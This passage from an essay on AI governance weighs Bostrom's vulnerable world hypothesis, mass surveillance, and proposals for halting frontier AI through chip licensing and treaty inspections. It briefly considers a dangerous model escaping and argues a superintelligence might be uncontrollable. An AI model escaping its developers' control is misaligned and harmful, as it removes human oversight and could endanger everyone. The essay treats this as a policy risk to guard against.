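The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a world like this in 2019. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that at some level of technology, civilisation is almost certain to be destroyed unless it has become far better at policing and global cooperation. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018), which discusses an early version of Bostrom's paper, quotes his example of a physicist who discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Among billions of people with every kind of motive, a few would use such a bomb, and no prison sentence would deter them all.

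Bostrom concludes that lasting safety would require states to be able to stop individuals before they act, and the world to be able to stop states. In a passage reproduced in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, he calls this a reason for stronger surveillance and preventive policing, but one that other considerations could outweigh. His most extreme example is a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear, transmitting sound and video to be checked for signs of danger. At $140 each, the tags would cost less than 1% of the world's annual output, according to *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*.

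He does not claim the hypothesis is true, but The Next Web (2019) reports his view that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. A reader's reply to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, which critiques the argument, quotes him as saying that the case for surveillance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is likely.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on government. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that constant worldwide surveillance would make totalitarian rule more likely, including rule that nobody could overthrow, though its author has little confidence in these conclusions. The danger is still serious, because a system that could find five people secretly training an AI could also find five people secretly organising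 an opposition party.

The objection is stronger for prevention than for punishment. Someone who thinks a law is wrong can break it and go to jail, as Martin Luther King did in Birmingham, and the public can decide later who was right. Perfect prevention would have stopped the march, because it works equally well against people who are dangerously mistaken and people who would later have been judged right.

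Advanced AI does not yet resemble Bostrom's easy bomb. As long as a frontier model takes 10,000 chips to train, a government can watch a few hundred buildings instead of billions of people. His argument for mass surveillance would be much stronger if a dangerous model escaped or if training became cheap. This is a reason to begin a halt early, because a later one might require searching more of people's private lives.

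### Who would control the controllers?

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse a treaty that centralised AI hardware and tracked researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever built a superintelligence and kept control of it, perhaps as few as one to ten people, might hold unrivalled power. This comparison depends on whether a superintelligence could be controlled and how soon it could be built, which they leave open. They mostly argue that nobody could control one, in which case the race would end in extinction rather than dictatorship. If superintelligence turned out to be much further off than they fear, the world would have accepted decades of surveillance to prevent a tyranny that was not imminent.

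They suggest shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Aarne and Petrie add some that engineers could build into the hardware. The controls should go only into specialised AI chips, not into people's phones or personal computers. Chips in small clusters could always be free to run anything, and the hardware could prevent the authorities from withdrawing permission for a use once they had approved it as safe.

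Some safeguards against government abuse would make defectors harder to stop. Suppose every chip needed a regularly renewed licence to keep working. If one government issued all the licences, it could shut down a secret project in minutes, but it could also shut off the AI chips of a newspaper it disliked. Aarne and Petrie propose that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough. No government acting alone could then shut off its critics' chips, but a single licensing state that sympathised with a defector could keep the project running.

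The draft treaty has the same difficulty. The United States and China would both have to agree to a surprise inspection, so either could block a search of its own laboratories. This veto would protect each country from harassment by the other, but it would also protect a president or general who had secretly decided the halt was a mistake. The other country could still act alone, using its own intelligence and ultimately its own bombers. Against a defector who controlled a nuclear-armed state, prevention could risk nuclear war.
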